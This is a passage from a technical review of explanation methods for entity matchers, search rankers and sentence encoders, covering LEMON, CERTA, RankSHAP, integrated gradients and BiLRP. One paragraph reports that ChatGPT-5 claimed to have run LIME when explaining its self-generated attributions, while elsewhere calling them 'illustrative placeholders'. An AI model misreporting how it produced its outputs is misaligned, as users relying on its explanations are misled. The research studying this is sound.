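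CERTA also keeps one record fixed. To explain a non-match between records u and v, it looks for a third record w that the matcher matches with v. It copies values from w into u until the answer changes, and repeats this with many such records. A field's credit is the share of these changes in which CERTA had replaced that field. Because the copied values are real, u never becomes a half-empty record like those LIME produces.

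To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with those given the most credit, and plotted the matcher's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on matches. A smaller area under this curve indicates a more faithful explanation. The area was below 0.1 for LEMON and CERTA, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 for the self-explanations. LEMON's lead was smallest against ChatGPT-5 prompted to reason step by step, at 0.048 for single words.

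This test barely measures attribution potential. F1 does not count correctly rejected pairs, and removing words rarely turns a non-match into a match. The curve therefore falls mainly when removing words turns a match into a non-match, which is the effect LEMON's ordinary attributions measure.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their numbers. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME, and gave LIME's formulas, but in some answers it called the values "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb in which fields that disagree get positive scores and fields that agree get negative ones. Llama described a different method from one record to the next.

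LEMON and CERTA have to call the language model again for every altered pair. Ellmer, a hybrid method from Teofili and colleagues, makes fewer calls. It collects self-explanations from three different prompts, keeps the features most often ranked highly, and runs LEMON or CERTA on only those. Its faithfulness stayed close to that of the full methods. The paper reports up to ten times fewer calls in its summary and ten to a hundred times fewer in its results. However, Ellmer gives no credit to features that the self-explanations leave out, so it can miss some that influenced the model's output.

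The size of the units still matters with these matchers. Teofili and colleagues ranked the fields by CERTA's field credits, and again by the average credit of the words in each field. The rank correlation between the two lists averaged only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.35 for Claude (1 is perfect agreement). An explanation whose unit size is set automatically, as in LEMON, may therefore rank the fields differently from one that uses another size.

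### What holding a record fixed leaves out

Two records of 15 words each need 30 weights, while a table of all cross-input pairs needs 225 entries. The weights are also easy to add up. *Dual-Objective Fine-Tuning of BERT for Entity Matching* groups LIME's word weights into classes suited to the products and concludes that matchers based on the language model BERT focus on relevant classes better than older recurrent networks do. This comparison doesn't require knowing which word matched which.

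Each weight depends on the whole other record, though, so the two explanations can look inconsistent. Suppose a matcher adds 0.2 to the score if both records contain "black", and the second record contains it twice, in the name and in the description. When the second record is held fixed, "black" in the first gets a weight of 0.2. When the first is held fixed, each "black" in the second gets only 0.1 if the explainer keeps each word half the time, and 0.02 if it keeps each word 90% of the time, because removing one copy lowers the score only if the other is also gone. A reader of the second explanation could conclude that colour hardly matters. Landmark's added words can cause the same problem, since any word the records share then appears twice in the altered record.

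Like any pair of one-sided explanations, the two lists also count each match twice and don't show which words matched. A high weight for "case" in one record could come from a match with "case", "cover" or "leather" in the other.

Some methods do connect words across the records. Wang and Li (2022) proposed Minun, which searches for a short series of insertions, deletions and replacements that makes one record more like the other and changes the model's answer. For example, replacing "B20" with "A10" shows which two words conflict, but it doesn't show how much the other words contributed.

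*Explaining Entity Matching Models with CREW* (Benassi, Contalbo and colleagues, 2025) describes CREW, a method that groups related words from both records and gives each group one weight. It groups words that have similar meanings, come from the same field and have similar LIME weights. It then runs LIME again, hiding whole groups. Benassi and colleagues removed groups from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two accuracy curves, where a larger gap is better. With BERT-based matchers, the gap was 0.57 for CREW, 0.44 for LIME and 0.24 for Mojito. They didn't include Landmark or LEMON here.

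A group that contains both copies of a matching word brings back the null perturbation. In the first Belkin example, hiding "leather" in both records leaves the Jaccard similarity at 1, so the group would get no weight. CREW's groups are easier to read than 30 separate weights, but a low weight doesn't show that the group's words failed to match.

Another approach is to build the matcher itself from units that can span both records. WYM, which Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues present in *An Intrinsically Interpretable Entity Matching System*, extracts these units from the pair, scores the relevance of each, and combines the scores with a simple classifier that people can inspect. This approach is only an option for people who are free to replace their matcher.

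For an existing matcher, a user can start with the two lists and look for partners only for the few highest-weighted words. To find what "case" in the first record matched, the explainer can hide each word of the second record in turn, once with "case" visible and once with it hidden, and compute the second differences. With 15 words in the second record, this takes 32 runs of the matcher, including two with that record whole. If the second record repeats a word, the explainer has to hide all copies of it together, or the remaining copy will conceal the match.

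## Text search: explaining the ranking of documents for a query

A search engine scores each document against the query and sorts the documents by score, so users see the order instead of the scores. Researchers who adapted LIME and SHAP to text search mostly switched from explaining the score of one document to explaining the order of a whole list. They still gave each word its own credit, so none of the main methods has terms for pairs of words.

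### Crediting the words of one document

Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, describe a search system with an "explain" button next to each result. EXS leaves the query whole, makes 2,000 copies of the document with random words removed, and fits LIME's linear surrogate to the ranker's output for these copies. The version of LIME it uses expects a probability, so EXS turns each copy's score s into a probability of relevance in one of three ways:

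- **Top-k:** 1 if the copy scores higher than the k-th result, and 0 otherwise.
- **Score:** 1 − (s₁ − s)/s₁, where s₁ is the top result's score, with a maximum of 1.
- **Rank:** 1 − r/k, where r is the copy's place in the results, and 0 if it falls below the k-th result.

The score formula simplifies to s/s₁, so this option explains the raw score up to a constant factor and a cap. It works only if scores are positive. For example, if the top result scores −2 and a copy scores −4, the formula gives the worse document a "probability" of 2.

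Top-k labels can carry no information. If the top result scores 9, the tenth scores 4, and no copy of the top result scores below 6, every copy gets the label 1, so the surrogate can't learn which words matter. The labels are more useful for explaining why document A ranks above document B, which EXS does by setting k to B's rank. For the query "rail strikes", it attributed one news report's higher rank over another to the words "railway" and "union". But EXS masks only A's words here, so it can't show which of B's words lowered B's score.

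LIRME (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) also masks the document and keeps the query fixed. It fits the surrogate directly to the query-document scores, without converting them first (survey *Explainable Information Retrieval*, 2022).

Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present *ir_explain*, a software library that includes both methods, and use it to test how stable EXS is. They took a short passage about daily life in Thailand and made three tiny edits, such as replacing "several" with "multiple". The explanations before and after the edits shared only three of their ten strongest words, and "important" changed from counting for relevance to counting against it. This is a single example, and some of the difference may come from EXS's random choice of words to remove. Running EXS twice on the unedited passage would show how much.

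### Choosing an empty document

Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, used DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by comparing the network's activations for the document with those for a reference document and passing the difference back through the layers to the words. Because the query is the same in both cases, the words' credits explain why the document scores higher than the reference.

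For image classifiers, the reference is often a black picture, but there is no obvious equivalent for a document. Fernando and colleagues tried five:

- tokens outside the model's vocabulary
- words that are common in the whole collection
- words that are unlikely in the top 1,000 results for the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

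Researchers explained the top three results for 50 difficult queries with three neural rankers. For most pairs of reference inputs, the explanations shared less than half of their words. The unknown token was not equally empty for every ranker, because two rankers represented it by zeros and the third by the average of all word vectors. One of the first two, DRMM, also discarded such tokens before scoring. The reference taken from the bottom of the results probably matches the query a little, so explanations based on it answer a different question from the others, as with a runner-up baseline in image search.

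The explanations also differed markedly from LIME's. The table shows how many of LIME's ten strongest words were among DeepSHAP's strongest, with ranges over the five references:

| Ranker | Among DeepSHAP's top 50 | Among DeepSHAP's top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 64–89% | 82–96% |
| MatchPyramid | 76–80% | 81–84% |
| PACRR-DRMM | 58–64% | 58–64% |

This is a lenient test, since 50 words make a long explanation and the comparison ignores whether a word raised or lowered the document's score. For PACRR-DRMM, doubling the length of the list did not add any more of LIME's words. That ranker uses only the strongest matches for each query word, so DeepSHAP may have assigned no importance to most other words.

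Fernando and colleagues used LIME as the standard because its linear surrogate was over 90% accurate for every ranker. But LIME compares a document with copies that lack some of its words, while DeepSHAP compares it with a different document, so even when the surrogate fits well, the two can disagree without either being wrong. The rankers are older than today's transformer-based ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the problem of choosing a reference remains.

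### When every score falls by the same amount

A word can strongly affect each document's score without affecting the order. Suppose the query is "jaguar speed". Page A, about how fast the animal runs, and Page B, about its habitat, each gain 2 points from "jaguar", so that word doesn't affect which ranks higher. Page A also gains 1 point from "speed", while Page B gets 0.5 whatever the query is, perhaps because it is popular.

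| Query words kept | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| "Speed" | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| "Jaguar" | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Hiding "jaguar" lowers both scores by 2 and leaves the order unchanged. Whether the word gets any credit therefore depends on the value function. A pointwise explanation uses the score of one document, a pairwise explanation compares two documents, and a listwise explanation uses the whole order. One way to turn an order into a number is Kendall's tau, the share of document pairs that are in the same order as before minus the share that have switched. The Shapley values are:

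| Value function | "Jaguar" | "Speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (pointwise) | 2 | 1 |
| Score of B (pointwise) | 2 | 0 |
| Score of A minus score of B (pairwise) | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau with the original order (listwise) | 0 | 2 |

By linearity, the pairwise credits are A's pointwise credits minus B's, so they need no further model runs. The same subtraction works for document words. Unlike EXS, it also gives credit to B's words, with the sign reversed.

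The ranker can use "jaguar" even when the word's listwise credit is zero. If we add a page C about road speed limits, which gets 0.1 for any query and 1.4 for "speed", it comes last for the full query but first when "jaguar" is hidden. Kendall's tau then gives "jaguar" a credit of 1 and "speed" a credit of 1/3. Listwise methods usually reorder a fixed list of documents that the engine has already retrieved, and most of these match the main query words. The words that brought the documents into the list can therefore get little credit for their order.

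### RankLIME and RankingSHAP

RankLIME (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) keeps LIME's linear surrogate but fits it by minimising a different loss. According to *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025), it replaces the squared error in the scores with a distance between the ranker's order of the documents and the surrogate's. The distance is a smoothed version of a ranking measure, because the order itself changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for fitting the surrogate.

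*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand) changes only SHAP's value function. It applies the same mask to every document in the list, ranks the masked documents, and scores the mask by Kendall's tau between the new order and the original. Other measures can replace tau, such as one that considers only the top results or the position of a single document.

Their test case is a model that ranks job candidates and multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if they don't meet the job requirements. When every candidate on the list meets them, pointwise SHAP still gives the requirements the most credit, while RankingSHAP gives them almost none. The requirements have the same role here as "jaguar" did above.

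Heuss and colleagues also used two search datasets whose features are measurements of each query-document pair rather than words. For the three most important features, they measured how far each method's ranking of the features was from the correct one:

| Method | Average error in places, 46 features | Average error in places, 136 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise SHAP, averaged over the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
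| RankLIME | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |

But the "correct" ranking came from the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, computed with 65,536 samples. The result shows that RankingSHAP's estimates are accurate and that pointwise credits are a poor substitute for listwise ones, but not that Kendall's tau is the best measure of a change in order.

### RankSHAP's value function and axioms

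RankSHAP uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of search quality. If rel_j is the relevance of the document in place j, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_j \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

and NDCG is this sum divided by its value for the best possible order. A mistake near the top costs more than one further down, whereas Kendall's tau treats all swaps of neighbouring documents alike.

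The relevance values can come from human judges or from the ranker's own scores. With human labels, the credits show which words make the ranking good, and a word that makes it worse can get a negative credit. With the ranker's own scores, the original order always has an NDCG of 1, and the credits show which words keep the documents in that order. In the two-page example, the scores of 3 and 2.5 give the reversed order an NDCG of 0.96, so "speed" gets only 0.04. If a judge had labelled A relevant and B irrelevant, "speed" would get 0.37 and "jaguar" would still get zero.

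Chowdhury and colleagues restate the Shapley axioms with a ranking measure as the value function. Rank-Efficiency, Rank-Missingness and Rank-Symmetry are the usual efficiency, dummy and symmetry axioms. Rank-Monotonicity replaces linearity. It requires that if adding a word always helps one ranker at least as much as it helps another, the word gets at least as much credit for the first ranker.

They also require that the measure itself not fall when a document becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. NDCG violates the first requirement. A list with relevances 1 and 0 has an NDCG of 1, but raising the second document's relevance to 2 lowers the NDCG to 0.86, because the best possible order is now different. This doesn't affect the credits, since RankSHAP holds the relevance values fixed while it masks words.

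RankingSHAP, as Heuss and colleagues define it, inherits SHAP's axioms, as they claim. It uses Kendall's tau to give every mask a number, and the Shapley value satisfies the axioms for any function that does so. Chowdhury and colleagues write that RankingSHAP satisfies none of their own axioms, but they analyse a different formula, which uses tau to compare the ranker's order with a surrogate's. The axioms are therefore no reason to prefer NDCG to tau, though NDCG's emphasis on the top results may be.

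### How well RankSHAP worked

The main experiments used 250 queries from each of two collections, MS MARCO and Robust04. The rankers were BM25, a classical keyword formula, and models based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Each method could use 5,000 masks. A mask hid a word by removing every copy of it from both the query and the documents.

This joint masking resembles the "null" perturbations in record matching, which can cancel out a match. A keyword ranker doesn't have this problem, because the match disappears no matter how many copies of the word are hidden. But the credit for "speed" then combines its roles in the query and the documents. One feature gets all the credit for an exact match, while two features share the credit for a match between "speed" and "fast".

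To measure fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues scored each document by adding up the credits of the words it contains, using only the seven strongest words. They compared the resulting order with the ranker's by Kendall's tau. In a user study, 30 people saw sets of five passages with credits from a randomly chosen method, put the passages in order, and guessed the query. The table shows the results for the BERT ranker on MS MARCO, which the user study also used:

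| Method | Fidelity, 10 documents | Fidelity, 100 documents | Order chosen by people | Similarity of guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random credits | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 80% of document pairs were in the right order, compared with about 73% for RankingSHAP. RankSHAP's fidelity figures for BERT and T5 are the same on both collections in all twelve cases, while those of the three competing methods change, so the paper may contain a copying error.

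The fidelity test also doesn't quite fit listwise credits, which show that a word matters for the order but not which documents it raises or lowers. Suppose "dealership" makes the ranker correctly put a page about cars last. Hiding the word would move the page up and spoil the order, so "dealership" gets a positive credit. The test then adds this credit to the car page's score, which moves the page up even though the word made the ranker move it down.

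In the user study, RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP was 8% for ordering the passages and 19% for guessing the query according to the table, but 19.1% and 30.9% according to the paper's text. With 30 people and ten sets each, every method had about 60 sets. A difference of 0.04 in tau means one more correctly ordered pair in every five sets, which could well be chance. The advantage over random credits is much larger, so the explanations helped people see what the ranker was doing.

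### Which question each method answers

| Method | What it masks | What it explains | User's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXS | Words of one document | Converted score or rank | Why this document? Why above that one? |
| LIRME | Words of one document | Raw score | Why this document? |
| DeepSHAP | Nothing; it compares with a reference document | Score minus the reference's score | Why this document and not an "empty" one? |
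| RankLIME | Features of the listed documents | Order of the list | Why this order? |
| RankingSHAP | The same feature in every document | Similarity to the original order | Why this order? |
| RankSHAP | A word in the query and every document | NDCG | Why this order, or what makes it good? |

A third use of EXS is to show how the ranker understood the query, by adding up each word's credits over the top results. Instead of using word credits, Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, look for extra query words that make a simple keyword ranker reproduce the complex ranker's order. For "afghan flag", words such as "war" and "soldier" would indicate a different reading from "pole" and "mast". But a close match in order doesn't guarantee a readable answer. For the query about daily life in Thailand, Saha and colleagues got a list from this method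 that included "6.00", "put" and "though".

### What a table of word pairs would add

Suppose someone searches for flights "from Oslo to Rome" and the top result offers flights from Rome to Oslo. All the place names match, so a list of word credits could look the same as it would for a correct result. A table of pair credits would show whether the ranker matched "from Oslo" with "to Oslo", provided the query's features are "from Oslo" and "to Rome" and the document's are "from Rome" and "to Oslo". For a short query with an obvious topic, a reader can often guess from the word list which words were paired, so the table adds less.

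The amount of computation depends on the length of the document. A query of five words and a document of 1,000 distinct words have 5,000 cross-input pairs, and LIME's bilinear surrogate has 6,006 coefficients. A fused ranker needs at least that many runs for one document, or about 60,000 for the top ten. RankSHAP needs a similar number, since its 5,000 masks take 50,000 runs for ten documents, but 60,000 is only the minimum for a fit, and a stable fit would take several times more. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) notes that the computation in a fused model also grows with the square of the input's length. Doubling the length of a long document therefore doubles the number of runs and makes each run require up to four times as much computation.

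A dual encoder must encode at least six masked queries and 1,001 masked documents, for a total of at least 1,007 encodings. The search engine's stored document vectors don't help, because they all represent unmasked documents.

Using sentences as the document's features takes much less computation. With 40 sentences, the surrogate has 246 coefficients, and the explainer can then split only the best-matching sentences into words. But if two sentences state the same fact, hiding either one barely changes the score, and the explainer may split neither.

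Late-interaction retrievers, such as ColBERT, almost provide the table without extra computation. They keep a separate vector for each token, as *PLAID-PRF* (2026) describes, and the score adds up each query token's highest similarity to any document token. One can therefore read off each query token's best match. But suppose a query token has a similarity of 0.9 to one document token and 0.8 to another. Using only the maximum credits the first pair with 0.9 and the second with nothing, although removing the first document token would lower the score by only 0.1. If missing tokens count as zero and the explainer shares the dividends among the cross-input pairs alone, the pairs get 0.5 and 0.4. These credits still apply to token vectors, each of which depends on the surrounding words.

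### Dense retrievers and retrieval-augmented generation

Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to compute such tables by masking for retrievers that compare vectors. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) still explains the query and the document separately. It replaces the query with padding tokens while leaving the document whole, then does the reverse, and uses gradients to give each token a single attribution score.

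In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer from documents that a retriever has found. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) calculates Shapley values and pair interactions for such systems, but its players are whole retrievers. A positive interaction means that two retrievers duplicate each other's information, which is the opposite of the sign used for the indices above. Saha and colleagues suggest using their library to find the important words in a retrieval-augmented system, but only sketch how this would work.

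When a system passes retrieved passages to a language model, both the retrieval and the answer need explaining. A table for the retriever's score can show why a passage reached the language model, but not whether the answer relied on it. To measure that reliance, the explainer would have to mask the retrieved passages and use the probability of the answer as the value function. The interaction between two passages would be positive if the answer combines a date from one with a name from the other, and negative if each passage contains the whole answer.

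## Sentence similarity: attributing a score to pairs of words with gradients

Sentence encoders are dual encoders that score how similar two sentences are, usually with the same network on both sides. Someone who has the network's weights can compute its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. Several methods use these gradients to build a table of scores for word pairs without hiding any words.

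### Integrated gradients and the Aumann-Shapley value

A single gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and x would get no credit. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

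$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), so efficiency holds here too. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed the same formula in 1974 for games whose players can take part to any degree, and economists use it to divide the cost of a project among people with different demands. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) discusses a firm whose spending is the amount it buys multiplied by the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

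| Credit for the increase of 86 | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

The ordinary Shapley value, which changes the three quantities one at a time in every order, gives the same credits as Aumann-Shapley here, but the two can differ. For example, if the function is the minimum of two numbers, and they rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the Shapley value gives each number 0.5, but Aumann-Shapley gives the first number the full 1 because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods agree for every change in the inputs only if the function is a sum of products, each containing no variable more than once, plus functions of single variables.

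Owen's multilinear extension has this form, so the Shapley value of a masked score is also the Aumann-Shapley value of its extension. Halfway along the line, the extension averages the score over masks that keep each word with probability 0.5. At the same point, integrated gradients instead gives the network a blend of each word's vector and the baseline's. These blends correspond to no word, and the network may respond to them in ways it never would to real text.

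### Splitting the second difference into word pairs

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to two inputs. Let the encoder e turn sentences x and y into vectors with the dot product f(x, y) = e(x) · e(y), and let r and s be their baselines. The derivation starts from the second difference, with whole sentences in place of single features. Just as a difference is the integral of a derivative, a second difference is the double integral of a second derivative:

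$$f(x,y) - f(r,y) - f(x,s) + f(r,s) = \sum_{i,j}\int_s^y\!\int_r^x \frac{\partial^2 f(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_j}\,du_i\,dv_j$$

This holds for any smooth score with two inputs. For a dual encoder, it simplifies because neither vector depends on the other sentence. The second derivative is then a sum of products of first derivatives, one product for each component k of the vectors:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial e_k(u)}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial e_k(v)}{\partial v_j}$$

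The double integral therefore splits into two single ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of all the first derivatives of a vector, and its average along the line from the baseline to the sentence is the integrated Jacobian:

$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k(r + \alpha(x-r))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With J^y defined in the same way for the other sentence, the credit for input numbers i and j is

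$$A_{ij} = (x_i - r_i)\Bigl(\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,J^y_{kj}\Bigr)(y_j - s_j)$$

The network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as several hundred numbers. Each entry in the final table is the sum of the credits for all the numbers that belong to one pair of tokens.

The result is easier to understand if one adds up each word's part first. Integrated gradients, applied to every component of e(x), gives each word p a vector u_p, and these vectors add up to e(x) − e(r). The other sentence's words get vectors w_q in the same way, and the table's entries are

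$$M_{pq} = u_p \cdot w_q$$

This is the closed form from image search, with the network's location vectors replaced by each word's share of the sentence vector. It also applies when words interact within a sentence. Suppose an encoder's vector for "hot dog" is proportional to the product of the two words' strengths, and the sentence "sausage in a bun" matches it with a score of 1. "Hot" and "dog" each get half the vector, so each gets a match of 0.5 with the other sentence. The scores in the table add up to the full score, whereas under the Shapley-Taylor index the cross-input pairs got only 2/3 of it.

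### What the table adds up to

The entries add up to the second difference, which for a dual encoder is

$$(e(x) - e(r)) \cdot (e(y) - e(s))$$

The sum of the table can be very different from the score. Suppose the sentence vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and both baselines have the vector (2, 0). The score is 8, but the table adds up to (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0, because the similarity comes entirely from a direction that the baselines share. The three terms with a baseline are zero for every sentence only if the encoder maps the baseline to the zero vector.

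Möller and colleagues construct such a baseline from a string of padding tokens as long as the sentence. They subtract its vector from the sentence's vector, so that the baseline becomes zero. They also replace the cosine with a dot product, because the cosine of a zero vector is undefined. These changes amount to using the second difference as the new score. This score ranks sentence pairs differently from the old one, so they fine-tune the encoder on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity.

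The best adjusted model, based on the encoder MPNet, reached a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the human ratings when using the cosine, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. But the table explains the dot product, for which the adjusted model reached only 82.6. Someone who wants an exact table and uses the score it explains therefore loses about five points, rather than two, relative to the standard model's cosine.

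The table's sum equals the score exactly only if the integral is computed exactly. The explainer can start from the words or from the token vectors inside the network, and the integral is much easier to approximate at later layers. For the MPNet model, using 50 points on the line reduced the average gap between the table's sum and the score to 0.005 at the ninth layer. The seventh layer needed 1,000 points for a gap of 0.002, and at earlier layers the error had not started to fall after 2,500 points. With 2,500 points, a RoBERTa-based model with the same number of layers reached a gap of 0.01 at the input.

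When the baseline is zero, each row of the table adds up to the credit that ordinary integrated gradients gives that row's word with the other sentence left whole. These sums are much like the heat maps in image search.

Later work by the same group applied the method to encoders without any adjustment. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of the field, write that these approximate tables correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, but they give no figure. A high correlation would also leave open how far the table's sum is from the score. Apart from the error in the integral, that gap is

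$$f(r,y) + f(x,s) - f(r,s)$$

which takes only three extra scores to compute. It should not be assumed to be small. If the score is a cosine and both baselines are the same padding, f(r, s) is exactly 1, so the gap is close to zero only if the other two terms happen to add up to about 1.

### Integrated Hessians: one path for both inputs

An older method for pairs, Integrated Hessians, also works on models that process both inputs together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that the credit integrated gradients gives to feature i is itself a function of the input. Applying integrated gradients to that function shows how much feature j contributed to the credit of i:

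$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\,\Delta_j\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 t\,u\,H_{ij}(x' + t\,u\,\Delta)\,dt\,du$$

Here Δ is x − x′, and H_ij is the second derivative of F with respect to features i and j. The vector x contains the features of both inputs, so integrated Hessians moves them from the baseline together, whereas integrated Jacobians moves each sentence along its own line. For example, if the score is xy and both features go from 0 to 1, the second derivative with respect to x and y is 1 everywhere, and integrated Jacobians gives the pair the full score of 1. Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 to Γ_xy and 1/4 to Γ_yx, so the pair gets 1/2. The other half goes to Γ_xx and Γ_yy, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the features' main effects, although the score is 0 whenever either feature is 0.

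Integrated Hessians is efficient because all its terms add up to F(x) − F(x′), but that sum includes single-feature terms and within-input pairs as well as the cross-input table. These can help show how a model processes a sentence. For "this movie was not bad", a transformer that correctly classified the review as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network that classified it as negative had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

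The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). Janizek and colleagues therefore swap each ReLU for a smooth approximation before computing the explanation, without retraining the network. Integrated Jacobians doesn't need this step because it uses only first derivatives, with the dot product supplying the interaction between the inputs.

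With many features, Integrated Hessians was far faster than sampling. Janizek and colleagues estimated that computing the Shapley interaction index with just 200 samples would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians computes the credits for all pairs from second derivatives, which a graphics processor can calculate in parallel. Butler and colleagues applied integrated gradients a third time to assign credit to triples of features, and recovered the three-way products in an artificial function from a model trained on 500 samples.

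### BiLRP: passing relevance back through both encoders

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP for images. BiLRP uses the network's layers instead of a path from a baseline. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with an output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. LRP repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

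BiLRP does the same for pairs of neurons, one from each encoder. Tracking every pair would be impossible in a large network, but Eberle and colleagues prove that the result splits into separate runs of LRP. The explainer propagates each component k of the two vectors back to the inputs and then multiplies the results:

$$M_{pq} = \sum_k \text{LRP}_p(e_k, x)\;\text{LRP}_q(e_k, y)$$

This has the same form as the integrated-Jacobian table. The two methods differ only in how they divide each component of a sentence vector among the words.

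BiLRP's parameter γ controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. At γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to multiplying the second derivative by the two input values, which is noisy in deep networks. To compare values of γ, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so they knew the correct table. At γ = 0, some entries in the explanation were wrongly negative, and a small positive γ removed most of them.

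BiLRP's credits add up to the score only if the network consists of ReLU-type layers without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its inputs. Transformers break this condition in several places. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) fix most of this by treating two quantities as constants, the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the divisor that rescales each layer's output. The biases still leave a gap between the sum of the credits and the score. Because the attention weights are held constant, a word that changes the score only by redirecting attention gets no credit for doing so.

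| Method | Credit for the match xy | What all the credits add up to | Models it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | Pair 1 | Second difference of the whole inputs | Differentiable dual encoders |
| Integrated Hessians | Pair 1/2, each feature 1/4 | Score minus baseline score | Any model with second derivatives |
| BiLRP | Pair 1 | The score, if there are no biases | Dual encoders with a rule for every layer |

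Vasileiou and Eberle tested their version on a task with known answers. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, then compared each explanation with the actual pairs of matching nouns. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for the version based on plain second derivatives, and 0.67 for comparing the token vectors directly. The last method matched identical words of every kind, including those that the model had learned to ignore. This test relies on the model counting nouns. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so it mostly did, but some of the mismatch between the explanations and the noun pairs may reflect the model's mistakes.

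BiLRP has also exposed similarity scores that were right for the wrong reason. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and found that the model matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on them. A classifier built on its vectors averaged 88.6% accuracy over the two classes, but in images from one of the two sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The original CLIP similarly matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of both photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a test of truck types, a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This is better evidence than the tables alone, because a separate experiment confirms that the model used the logo.

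### What the tables showed about sentence encoders

Möller and colleagues computed tables for 1,000 sentence pairs with their adjusted MPNet model. The strongest 5% of word pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. In many sentence pairs, the strongest matches therefore added up to far more than the score, or to a negative number, and many weak entries made up the difference. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points required including 78% of all word pairs, so a short list of the top matches can be badly misleading about the total.

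Most of the highest credits went to pairs of nouns and verbs. This agrees with an earlier study by Nikolaev and Padó, which used specially constructed sentences instead of gradients. According to the survey, that study found that shared nouns affected similarity more than shared verbs did. Vasileiou and Eberle found a similar preference in a standard BERT model not trained on similarity. Its strongest positive interactions were between nouns, between nouns and verbs, and between nouns and the end-of-sentence marker that BERT adds, which has no meaning of its own. This model's scores had a rank correlation of only 20 with human ratings, compared with 85 for an encoder trained for the task.

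Negation produced mixed results. In one example, the MPNet model correctly matched "not … good" with "bad", and in another "poorly" lowered the score. Opitz and colleagues nevertheless consider negation one of the best-supported weaknesses of text-similarity models, because several studies using different methods found that the models are not sensitive enough to it. In one of these studies, search models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance.

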